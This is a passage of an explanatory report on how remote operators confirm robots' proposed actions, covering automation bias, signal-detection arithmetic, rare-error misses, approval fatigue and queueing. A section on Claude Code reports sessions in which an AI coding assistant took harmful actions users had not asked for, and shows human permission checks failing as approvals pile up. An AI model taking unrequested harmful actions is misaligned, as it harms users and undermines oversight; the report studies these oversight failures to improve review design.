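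Ordinary training on a system does not seem to be enough. The RoboLeader participants had about 90 minutes of instruction and practice before the missions, and had to score 90% in an assessment, recognise every map icon and do every task without help. The six who approved every wrong detour had passed, and they knew that RoboLeader was not completely reliable. Their training covered how to read the map and answer a proposal. It would be useful to know whether practice on wrong proposals, with feedback after each one, would have helped them more. The International AI Safety Report similarly recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs.

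### Good proposals refused

People also reject advice that they should have taken. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) recorded how air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, and later showed the same controllers disguised replays of their own solutions, presented as a computer's proposals. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, but still rejected some of their own.

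A controller who rejects his own earlier solution may distrust the computer, or may have several good solutions and prefer a different one that day. Robot paths are similar, since there are often two or three sensible ways round a parked lorry. A refusal in the log therefore doesn't prove that the operator found a mistake. Some operators may refuse a path because they would have drawn it slightly differently, which raises the false-rejection rate without catching any errors.

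In the RoboLeader results, refusing more proposals did not mean judging them better. Wright and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire meant to identify people who become complacent around machines. In the two-route experiment, participants who scored higher for complacency refused more of the good detours, though one would expect them to accept more proposals, and they made worse route decisions overall. The questionnaire explained only 11% of the variation in refusals, so it would be a poor way to select staff.

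A good proposal can also account for something a person would have missed. In another of Layton and colleagues' cases, pilots could pass a storm to the north, with a tailwind, or to the south, into a headwind. Of the ten who drew their own routes, four went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. People can overlook evidence even when no machine proposes an answer, so a fleet that removed proposals to keep its operators alert would lose some that were better than the operators' own choices.

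Refusing a good path usually does less harm than accepting a bad one, because the robot waits and the operator can offer an alternative. But waiting is also risky in a live lane or on a level crossing, and a team that refused 31% of good proposals would soon be pressed to refuse fewer. If a manager responded by praising high approval rates, operators could refuse fewer good proposals but also catch fewer bad ones. The two-route participants might then have answered like the one-route group, since both groups were about equally able to tell good detours from bad.

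### From students and pilots to remote assistants

Remote operators are doing their own job, so they are probably less prone to accept wrong proposals than students who take part in a short experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that did and did not find automation bias. Five of those that found it used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Of seven studies in which experts did their own kind of task, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none. The survey concludes that much of the effect in earlier studies may have come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

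That is a comparison between studies that differ in many ways, not an experiment. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict an outcome, which is harder than recognising something in front of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that reviewers have proposed inexperience, overconfidence, mental load, trust and interface design as contributing factors, but that it is unclear whether any of them contributes consistently.

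Experience does not seem to protect people from the way a proposal frames their search. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. The effect came from the steps that the tool led pilots through. Of these findings, this one is the most likely to carry over to remote assistants, because an assistant who receives a finished path goes through similar steps.

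The catch rates of 46% and 83% should not be applied to real operations. They come from participants who played a game for an hour and a half, in which a third of the proposals were wrong and mistakes hurt nobody. With the one-route map, participants also believed the detour was at least as safe as their current route, so a wrong approval seemed to risk only a needless detour. An operator who knows that a wrong lane change could injure someone may look harder, but one who has seen mostly good proposals for six months may not.

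The convoy participants also had more context than many remote assistants do. They followed the same vehicles for half an hour at a time and received the commander's messages as they came in. A Waymo agent moves from one car's request to another's, so the agent has less to remember but is also less likely to know about a change that would make the proposal wrong.

More recent studies of remote robot supervision are closer to the operator's job, but some do not test whether people refuse a wrong proposal. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines when people step in. Participants with different levels of expertise supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored unknown tunnels, and intervened when it got into difficulty. The researchers had recorded the robot's actions beforehand, so everyone saw the same failures until they intervened. This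 method would suit a confirmation experiment well. Researchers could take recorded requests from a real fleet, alter some to make the proposal wrong, and compare new and experienced staff on identical scenes.

Such an experiment should also vary whether anything checks the human's answer afterwards. Nothing did in the convoy and flight-planning studies, so the decision was plainly the human's. A robotaxi checks the road again before it moves, and its operator knows that. The second check makes a wrong approval less dangerous, but it also gives a tired operator a reason to rely on the car instead of looking carefully.

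## Why rare errors are missed, and more so as approvals pile up

Robots in everyday use are probably wrong far less often than RoboLeader was. That alone makes each mistake harder to catch, even for an operator who is rested and distrusts the software. Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure used to compare the convoy groups, explains why.

### How suspicious is suspicious enough

Suppose an operator's impression of how bad each proposal looks can be expressed as a number. Right proposals average 0, wrong ones average something higher, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because a good path may look alarming when it passes close to a parked van, and a path towards a hidden worker may look clear.

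The distance between the two averages is the operator's sensitivity, d′. When d′ = 0, the operator cannot tell correct actions from incorrect ones. The examples below use d′ = 2, which describes an operator who is good at the job but makes some mistakes.

Because the curves overlap, the operator also needs a criterion, the point on the scale above which to refuse. A lower criterion catches more wrong proposals but also refuses more right ones. Sensitivity depends on the operator's skill, the pictures and the time available, while the operator chooses the criterion, though seldom consciously.

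Suppose the operator wants to give as many correct answers as possible, and treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Some impression is L times as common among wrong proposals as among right ones. If p is the prevalence, the odds that a proposal giving this impression is wrong are

L × p / (1 − p).

Refusing is the better bet when those odds are above 1, which means when L is greater than

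β = (1 − p) / p.

When 50% of proposals are wrong, β is 1, so the operator refuses any proposal that looks more like a wrong one than a right one. At 10%, there are nine right proposals for every wrong one, so β is 9 and the operator refuses only proposals that look at least nine times as typical of a wrong proposal as of a right one. At 1%, β is 99.

For the two bell curves, this rule gives

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

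false-rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β / d′),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 2 and a prevalence of 10%, ln β is 2.20 and half of that is 1.10. The catch rate is therefore Φ(−0.10), or 46%, and the false-rejection rate is Φ(−2.10), or 1.8%. The table gives the results for 1,000 proposals.

| Prevalence | β | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Wrong proposals approved | Right proposals refused |
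|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 79 of 500 | 79 of 500 |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 1.8% | 54 of 100 | 16 of 900 |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 of 10 | less than 1 of 990 |
| 1%, with a miss 100 times as costly | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 2 of 10 | 158 of 990 |

The operator's eyesight, screen and level of care are the same in every row. In the third row, the operator looks properly at all 1,000 proposals, refuses one or two, and gives about 990.5 correct answers on average. Someone who approves everything without looking gives 990. Scoring operators on their share of correct answers would therefore give them almost no reason to look.

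### What a miss costs

Few people would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false rejection, the best cut-off is β divided by k. With k = 100 and a prevalence of 1%, the cut-off is 0.99, which brings the catch rate back to about 84%.

The drawback is that operators would refuse about 158 good proposals in every 1,000, and about 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes. If replacing each refused proposal with another plan took a minute, this would add nearly three hours of work per 1,000 requests, on top of the time the robots spent waiting. Any pressure to refuse less often would move the criterion back towards the third row.

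An on-board check eases the conflict. Suppose the robot stops nine out of ten of the wrong plans that an operator approves. A miss is then 10 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of 100 times, so the best operator is more lenient, catching about 44% of the wrong plans and refusing 16 good ones per 1,000 plans. Fewer wrong plans still take effect, about 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 1.6. This works only if the robot's check catches mistakes that the operator misses. If both miss the same ones, such as a plan that endangers a worker neither has detected, the operator's leniency lets more wrong plans take effect.

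Better sensitivity helps without forcing this choice. At a prevalence of 1% and with equal costs, an operator with a d′ of 3 would catch 49% of wrong proposals and refuse about one good proposal per 1,000. With a d′ of 1.4, roughly that of the convoy participants who saw the one-route map, the operator would catch about 0.5% of wrong proposals.

### Better robots and longer queues

When a developer improves its software, the operators become worse checkers. Suppose an update cuts the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 1%. The operators' catch rate falls from 46% to 10%, but the number of wrong plans they miss also falls, from about 54 per 1,000 proposals to about 9. The fleet is safer, and nearly all of the gain comes from the software. The operators stop one wrong plan per 1,000 proposals after the update, down from 46.

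If the software gets worse again, perhaps because the fleet has moved to a new city, operators used to 1% of plans being wrong would face 100 wrong plans per 1,000 with a criterion suited to 10. They would approve about 90 of those 100 until they adjusted, compared with 54 for operators who had never worked with the better software.

Asking operators to approve more plans can also let more wrong plans through. Suppose a fleet's software makes 100 wrong plans a week and carries out any plan it doesn't send for approval. With a narrow trigger, it sends 500 requests, 80 of them for wrong plans. Wrong plans make up 16% of the requests, and operators catch 57% of the wrong ones, or about 45. A cautious manager then widens the trigger, so the software sends 5,000 requests, 95 of them for wrong plans. Wrong plans now make up only 1.9% of the requests, and operators catch about 17% of the wrong ones,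 or about 16. The number of wrong plans carried out each week rises from about 55 to 84.

This result assumes that operators treat both mistakes as equally bad. If they treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false rejection, they stop about 79 wrong plans with the narrow trigger and 86 with the wide one, but with the wide trigger they also reject about 1,230 good plans a week instead of 290. The extra requests help only if operators keep rejecting plans readily when nearly all of them are fine, and research on rare targets suggests that few people do.

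### Rare things on roads and in luggage

The model describes an ideal decision-maker, and real people might behave differently. Psychologists have tested something close to the model since 2005, when *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) reported an experiment in which people looked for objects in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This is usually called the low-prevalence effect.

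*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) is the closest match to remote assistance. Drivers watched clips from real dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and reported whether the clip contained a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. They missed 18% of the hazards when half the clips had one and 40% when 4% did. When hazards were rarer, the false alarm rate also fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, while d′ hardly changed (2.3 and 2.5). The theory predicts this pattern when people become more reluctant to report a hazard but see just as well.

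Another 32 drivers did the same task with hazards in 10% and 1% of the clips. The table compares the share of hazards they caught with the share the formula above gives for an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.4.

| Share of clips with a hazard | Ideal observer | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 82% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 4% | 45% | 60% |
| 1% | 24% | 43% |

The drivers' catch rate fell as hazards became rarer, but less steeply than the ideal observer's. They were less willing to let possible hazards pass than they would have been if they had aimed only for accuracy, perhaps because they didn't want to miss an accident. The worked figures above therefore probably exaggerate how far a real operator's catch rate would fall. The bottom row is uncertain because each driver saw only five hazards in that session. A catch rate of 43% still means that drivers failed to report more than half of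 the hazards.

People can miss rare hazards more often even when those hazards are very dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed the same drivers' answers after sorting the clips by how dangerous 48 other drivers had judged them. Drivers missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall. But when they learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even those at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%.

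People also tend to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if targets overall are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items that turned up in more than 1% of cases 92% of the time, but found the 30 items that turned up in fewer than 0.15% of cases only 27% of the time. Similarly, a remote operator could see many wrong proposals about cones and parked vans, which keep the overall error rate up, but only one a year about a level crossing. Practice at catching the common errors may not help the operator much in catching the rare one.

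### Trained eyes

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how often expert readers missed the same cancers in the clinic and in a set where cancers were common. The readers missed 30% in the clinic and 12% when cancers were common, according to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

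Newly trained airport screeners also missed rare threats (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). They did better on a set of bags that contained many banned objects, and the improvement lasted into the next set, where threats were rare again (Hopkin, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). If people adjust just as slowly in the other direction, operators used to good software would take some time to notice that it had got worse.

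The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, and their sensitivity did not change reliably. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without a time limit. They saw signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because those lacked the necessary data.

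### Doubts about the effect

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people often do see the rare target but have already pressed the wrong key. They let half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. Participants without that option missed 10% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches and 31% when they appeared in 2%. Those who could correct their answers missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to be reliable. Answers before a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than answers before a success, which fits the idea that people had fallen into a habit of pressing "nothing there".

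Other results limit this explanation. Drivers in the study by Kosovicheva and colleagues still missed 34% of the rare hazards and 18% of the common ones when they could change each answer. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds, and Fleck and Mitroff expected slower work such as radiology to escape the effect. They cited a 2003 study of radiologists that had found none, but the later comparison in breast screening found a large one. A remote operator who spends a few seconds on each request works at a pace much closer to the keyboard task, so some wrong approvals may well be slips that the operator notices too late to take back if the car pulls away at once.

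Feedback also affects the size of the effect. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling drivers after each clip whether they had been right, the effect almost vanished, and drivers missed 27% of hazards at the low prevalence and 24% at the high one. When drivers were told only about the hazards they had missed, the figures were 26% and 16%. Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every answer. A plausible reason is that a long run of "correct" teaches people how rare the target is. Fleck and Mitroff still found the effect without feedback, but they told people before each set of pictures how common targets would be.

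Remote operators probably get lopsided feedback. After a good approval, they see the car drive off safely. After a refusal, the car does something else, and nobody learns whether the original plan would have hurt anyone. Even a wrong approval often ends without harm, because the car's own check stops it or a pedestrian steps back. So operators mostly learn that approving was fine. In the road experiment, feedback that reported only misses weakened the effect, and operators get nearly the reverse of that feedback.

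### Remedies that failed

Warning people that they often miss rare events does little to help. Kosovicheva and colleagues gave this warning to half of the 32 drivers in their last experiment and told them to look for the rare hazards, but those drivers missed about as many as the others. Wolfe told Scientific American, in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this tendency.

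Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other attempts that did not remove the effect. Researchers showed people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at, divided the picture into halves, filmed the participants, and made them wait before answering. Filming helped people find targets in general, but not rare ones in particular. Adding a second reader has had mixed results, which fits the earlier finding that two-person crews followed wrong advice as often as people working alone.

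One experiment eliminated the effect by asking participants to pick out the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. But this method produces a candidate in every picture, so participants must still judge whether it is a target. When other researchers added that question, the effect returned. Similarly, an operator asked to name the riskiest point on every proposed path would probably look harder at the scene, but might still approve the path as usual.

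Rewards help to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the targets earned unequal rewards, but that rarity affected their search more than reward did. In terms of the model, people consider the consequences of a miss, but probably not enough to refuse 158 good proposals in every 1,000.

The most promising remedy has been to plant known targets among the real ones. Becker and colleagues found that this works mainly when the planted targets resemble the real ones.

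### The fiftieth prompt

The rarity of errors can explain why operators catch only a small share of them even at the start of a shift. Approval fatigue should lower that share as the shift goes on, and the best recent evidence comes from software. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. As with a robot and its remote operator, the machine proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it.

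Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company that ran the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

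Part of the drop from 17% to 5% could happen without fatigue. Suppose that a tester starts with no idea how often the assistant proposes something dangerous and learns from experience. After n harmless prompts, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate such chances, puts the probability that the next one is dangerous at 1 in n + 2. That is 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. A perfectly alert tester with a d′ of 2 who followed the accuracy rule would catch 54% of dangerous commands after five harmless prompts and 17% after 50. These rates are much higher than in the study, but the proportional drop is about the same.

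The rate of false rejections, meaning refusals of safe commands, could help show which explanation is right. A tester who has learned that danger is rare refuses fewer safe commands as well as fewer dangerous ones, and d′ stays the same. A tired tester stops reading, so the catch rate falls towards the false-rejection rate. Anthropic did not publish the testers' false-rejection rate, but in real use people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands about as often, their 5% catch rate after 50 prompts was close to nominal confirmation, while the 17% early on still showed some checking. The comparison is rough because ordinary users are different people doing different work, and some of the commands they refuse are presumably bad.

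### What the Anthropic figures can bear

Anthropic published the study to support replacing human approval with the automatic check in its own product, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about deliberate attacks.

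Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measures how people respond on average and cannot show whether a few careful testers caught nearly everything, as two of the 20 people in one convoy group did. Anthropic also does not say that it placed the planted command at random. If fast, careless testers got through more prompts, they would be over-represented among those who saw the command after the fiftieth prompt, and the decline would partly reflect that difference between testers. Mistakes also had no consequences, because the testers were not working on their own code.

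Some evidence comes from real work. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. At the level of damage to a live system, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

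Users approved 97% of individual permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The planted command is much better evidence of this, because an approval rate alone cannot show it.

Users rejected 39% of the whole-task plans that Claude Code presented. Anthropic thinks this is because people scrutinise plans more closely. A plan is longer, comes up less often, and arrives before any work has been done, which could all encourage people to think about it. But people may also reject a sound plan because they want something else, as the air traffic controllers did with some of their own solutions. So the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans or how often they reject good ones. It does show that the same people, using the same tool, don't approve everything by habit. Remote operators might therefore think more carefully if they were asked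 once about a whole detour instead of about each lane change, although nobody seems to have tested this on robots.

Approval fatigue has led many users to stop answering the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

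### From warnings to streets

People learn to click past browser warnings about unsafe sites, and doctors learn to click past software warnings about possible drug interactions, because the warnings rarely matter to them. Clicking past is often right, so the override rate of a drug alert, like an approval rate, does not separate justified decisions from careless ones.

A doctor who overrides a drug alert has usually examined the patient and chosen the drug before the alert appears. A remote operator approves a path the robot chose and may have formed no view of the scene beforehand, so the approval may involve less judgement than the override. In this respect the operator is more like a mammogram reader, who also has to decide whether anything is wrong in an unfamiliar picture.

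Remote operators have other advantages over software testers. Answering requests is an operator's main job, while a permission prompt interrupts a developer in the middle of other work. Operators cannot switch the requests off, though a manager can let the robots do more without asking. A street scene is also easier to take in than a line of code, at least when the cameras show what matters. Many robots ask only when they are stuck, so the share of wrong proposals may be higher than among routine commands, which would make errors harder to miss. That advantage shrinks if a fleet requires its cars to ask at every dark traffic light.

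Variety in the requests, such as a fallen tree followed by a street party, may not be enough to keep operators alert. Some studies of long, monotonous watches suggest that variety helps, but drivers still missed the rare hazards in the dashboard clips, even though the hazards ranged from animals and pedestrians to swerving cars.

It is not known whether remote operators tire after 50 requests, as the testers apparently did. If they do, operators with higher loads would tire sooner. At half a minute per request, an operator with a load of 85% would reach the fiftieth request about half an hour into the shift, and one with a load of 14% after about three hours.

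## Time pressure: robots per operator and the waiting queue

A busy operator tires sooner and also keeps robots waiting. A stopped car may block a lane and annoy its passengers, so the operator has a reason to answer faster and spend less time checking. This time pressure depends on how many robots each person serves, how often the robots request confirmation, and how long each answer takes.

### How many robots one person can serve

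Two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate. It starts from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get the robot working properly again. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once, is

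fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose a delivery robot runs for ten minutes between requests and an operator spends 30 seconds on each one. Fan-out is then 630 / 30 = 21, because the operator finishes with the twenty-first robot just as the first needs help again. By the same formula, a ratio of 43 cars per person, like Waymo's in February 2026, is possible only if each car runs unaided for at least 42 times as long as a request takes, which is 21 minutes for 30-second requests.

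Fan-out rises if robots need help less often or people help them faster. Neither change is always an improvement. For example, a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so its neglect time rises although it gets less done. Neglect time also depends on the user, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

Olsen and Goodrich divided the work of an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into a command. They thought that understanding the situation probably does the most to limit fan-out (the number of robots one operator can manage), however capable the robots are, because the operator has to do it again after every switch. A robot that sends a finished proposal with an approve button takes over most of the planning and the command. The operator still has to understand the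 situation, but can skip that step without the log showing it.

The formula leaves out the quality of the operator's decisions. In the delivery example, an operator who approved everything in three seconds would have a fan-out of 201. Olsen and Goodrich counted only robots that perform acceptably, but they warned that momentary performance can mislead, since a robot may be moving toward its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a car that pulls away after a careless approval looks like a success until the plan goes wrong.

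### Waits that nobody notices

Fan-out also assumes that a person attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the delivery robots wait an average of 30 seconds for an operator's attention, fan-out falls from 21 to 11. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

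To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, an easier one with 7 events that forced them to change their plans and a harder one with 13. Three people had only a table of times and targets, and three had the same information as a coloured timeline. Another three had the timeline plus a computer that warned of busy periods and recommended changes. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

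Waits that nobody noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, counting the waits cut the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the kind of help. The cut was smallest for people with the automatic version, but their drones still waited for new orders because nobody had realised they needed them.

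The people who received recommendations struggled most clearly. They kept trying to perfect the schedule, as the computer suggested, and lost track of drones that needed their attention. Each group had only three people, so this could be chance, but it fits the earlier finding that a proposal directs a person's search. Here the proposals drew attention away from other vehicles as well as from the evidence.

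Fleet robots that send a request when they are stuck remove most of the unnoticed waiting. The remaining delay comes mainly from the queue.

### The control room as a queue

A team of remote operators works much like a telephone call centre. Requests arrive at random moments, the next free operator takes the one that has waited longest, and some requests take longer than others. Engineers use a formula called Erlang C to work out how long callers wait in such a system. Let c be the number of operators and S the average time they spend on a request. Let a be the number of requests that arrive per second multiplied by S, which is the number of operators the work would keep fully busy. The load ρ is a / c. The chance that a robot has to wait at all is

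C = [aᶜ / c! × 1 / (1 − ρ)] / [Σ aᵏ / k! + aᶜ / c! × 1 / (1 − ρ)],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to c − 1. The average wait for all robots, including those that an operator serves at once, is

average wait = C × S / (c − a).

With 10 operators, 30 seconds per request and 16 requests a minute, a is 8 and the load is 80%. C is 0.41, so the average wait is 0.41 × 30 / 2, or about 6 seconds. The table shows what happens as more requests arrive.

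| Requests per minute | Time per request | Load | Robots that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 seconds | 70% | 22% | 2 seconds |
| 16 | 30 seconds | 80% | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 30 seconds | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 30 seconds | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 19 | 20 seconds | 63% | 13% | 0.7 seconds |

When requests rise from 16 to 19 a minute, the average wait in the queue becomes eight times as long. If operators then cut each review from 30 seconds to 20, the wait almost disappears, and robots get their answers after about 21 seconds instead of 80. Over an hour, with 1,140 requests, the robots together spend nearly 19 fewer hours standing still.

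The harm from shorter reviews is much harder to see. Suppose 10% of the proposals are wrong and operators have a d′ of 2 when they review each one for 30 seconds. If every extra second adds independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of viewing time, so it falls to about 1.6 at 20 seconds. By the accuracy rule from the discussion of rare errors, the operators would stop 34 of the hour's 114 wrong proposals instead of about 53. The square-root assumption probably overstates the loss for scenes that an expert takes in at a glance. But even if the loss were half as large, a manager would see the queue vanish within minutes and would learn about the extra wrong approvals only when one of them led to a collision or a complaint.

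Hiring also shortens the queue. With 12 operators instead of 10, and the full 30 seconds for each request, the average wait at 19 requests a minute is about 4 seconds. Pooling operators helps too. When one operator works alone at 80% load with a fixed group of robots, the robots wait two minutes on average, compared with 6 seconds in the pool of ten. However, pooled operators do not know the robots whose proposals they are judging.

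The formula works only when requests arrive more slowly than operators can answer them. Ten operators who take half a minute each can answer 20 requests a minute. If 30 a minute arrive for half an hour, 300 robots will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. If the rate then drops to 16 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only four requests a minute and takes another 75 minutes to clear. Cutting reviews to 20 seconds would have prevented the backlog, so operators are most tempted to hurry during a surge.

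### Load, deadlines and accuracy

Cummings and Mitchell wrote that operators who are busy more than 70% of the time perform significantly worse. They cited a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers, a 1983 book on systems engineering, and a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. In that experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, and their performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16.

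In the delivery example, a limit of 70% would cut the number of robots per operator from 21 to 14. But a sharp limit at 70% is not well established. People with 16 missiles were busier than people with 8 and also had more to keep in mind, so either could have caused the decline. A similar experiment with 42 students failed to confirm earlier estimates of how many missiles one person can handle. None of this work measured catch rates. The figure is a reason to keep some slack in the schedule, but nobody knows whether remote operators miss more wrong proposals at 75% than at 65%.

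A manager who watches only waiting times would get no warning at 70%, because the average wait in a room of ten is still about 2 seconds. The strain may show earlier when one person supervises several vehicles. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier, and that a computer model predicted results better once it included this relation. Busy operators are slower to notice which vehicle needs them, which adds to the delay from the queue.

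Too little work can also affect judgement. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry and picked out those that might need help. A separate remote operator provided the help. Participants did best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the vehicles didn't need. In a confirmation queue, the same tendency would lead to more false rejections. But watching vehicles for trouble is a different job from answering requests, so the best number in that experiment is weak evidence of how many robots an operator can assist.

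Direct evidence on deadlines comes mainly from aviation. In Olson and Sarter's consent experiment, time pressure made it harder for pilots to notice conflicts. They did particularly badly when the instruction was sound but the automation would have carried it out in an unsuitable way. A remote operator faces this problem when a robot proposes a path that reaches the right place by a bad route, and checking the route takes longer than checking the destination.

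The convoy participants could take as long as they liked to decide and still approved many wrong detours, so more time alone is not enough to prevent rubber-stamping. To measure how much time pressure adds to the problem, researchers would have to vary the number of waiting robots and plant wrong proposals among the requests, and none of these experiments did both.

### Which request to answer first

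Suppose three robots are waiting for one operator, with requests that will take 60, 20 and 10 seconds to answer. If the operator answers them in that order, the robots wait 0, 60 and 80 seconds, or 47 on average. If the operator takes the shortest first, they wait 0, 10 and 30 seconds, or 13 on average. The operator does the same amount of work either way, and no order gives a lower average wait than shortest first.

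In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues reported two experiments on whether people work well when software picks the order of their tasks. Thirty participants in each experiment used robots to search a simulated office building for disaster victims. When a robot got into trouble, the participant had to steer it by hand to its next waypoint.

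In the first experiment, each participant had six robots and all the failures were equally hard. Participants noticed failures sooner with a panel that listed every robot in trouble than with no alarms. A panel that showed one robot at a time, in order of arrival, did not help reliably. The second experiment had eight robots and four kinds of failure, some of which took much longer to fix than others. The table gives the averages for a 15-minute session.

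| | Participant chose from the full list | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False reports of a victim | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People who chose which robot to fix next fixed the most robots, but they also missed the most victims in the camera pictures and reported more frustration. Lewis and colleagues suggested that choosing a robot took attention away from the search. Shortest job first was not the worst on any of these measures.

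The researchers drew different conclusions from the same data. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), who first reported the second experiment in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, took it as a sign that software can schedule an operator's attention. Lewis and colleagues, looking at both experiments, wrote that they had failed to confirm this. They suspected that people lose efficiency when they don't choose their own next task, or that the software's order clashed with what participants wanted to do. In a further analysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues also tried to explain why good advice had brought no improvement. They argued that people sometimes have trouble following guidance in the form they receive it.

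In Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, participants resolved more failures when the alarms were 90% reliable than when they were 50% reliable, but they also received more alerts and reported a higher workload. They performed equally well with the shortest-job queue and the full list.

In a long queue, shortest job first lets requests that an operator can approve at a glance keep overtaking slower ones, which are more likely to involve a hidden worker or a confusing junction. The software also has to guess how long a request will take before anyone has looked at it. It could mislabel a dangerous scene as a quick job, and an operator who expects a quick job is less likely to look for trouble. Operators who choose their own requests may also take the easy ones first if their managers score them on handling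 time.

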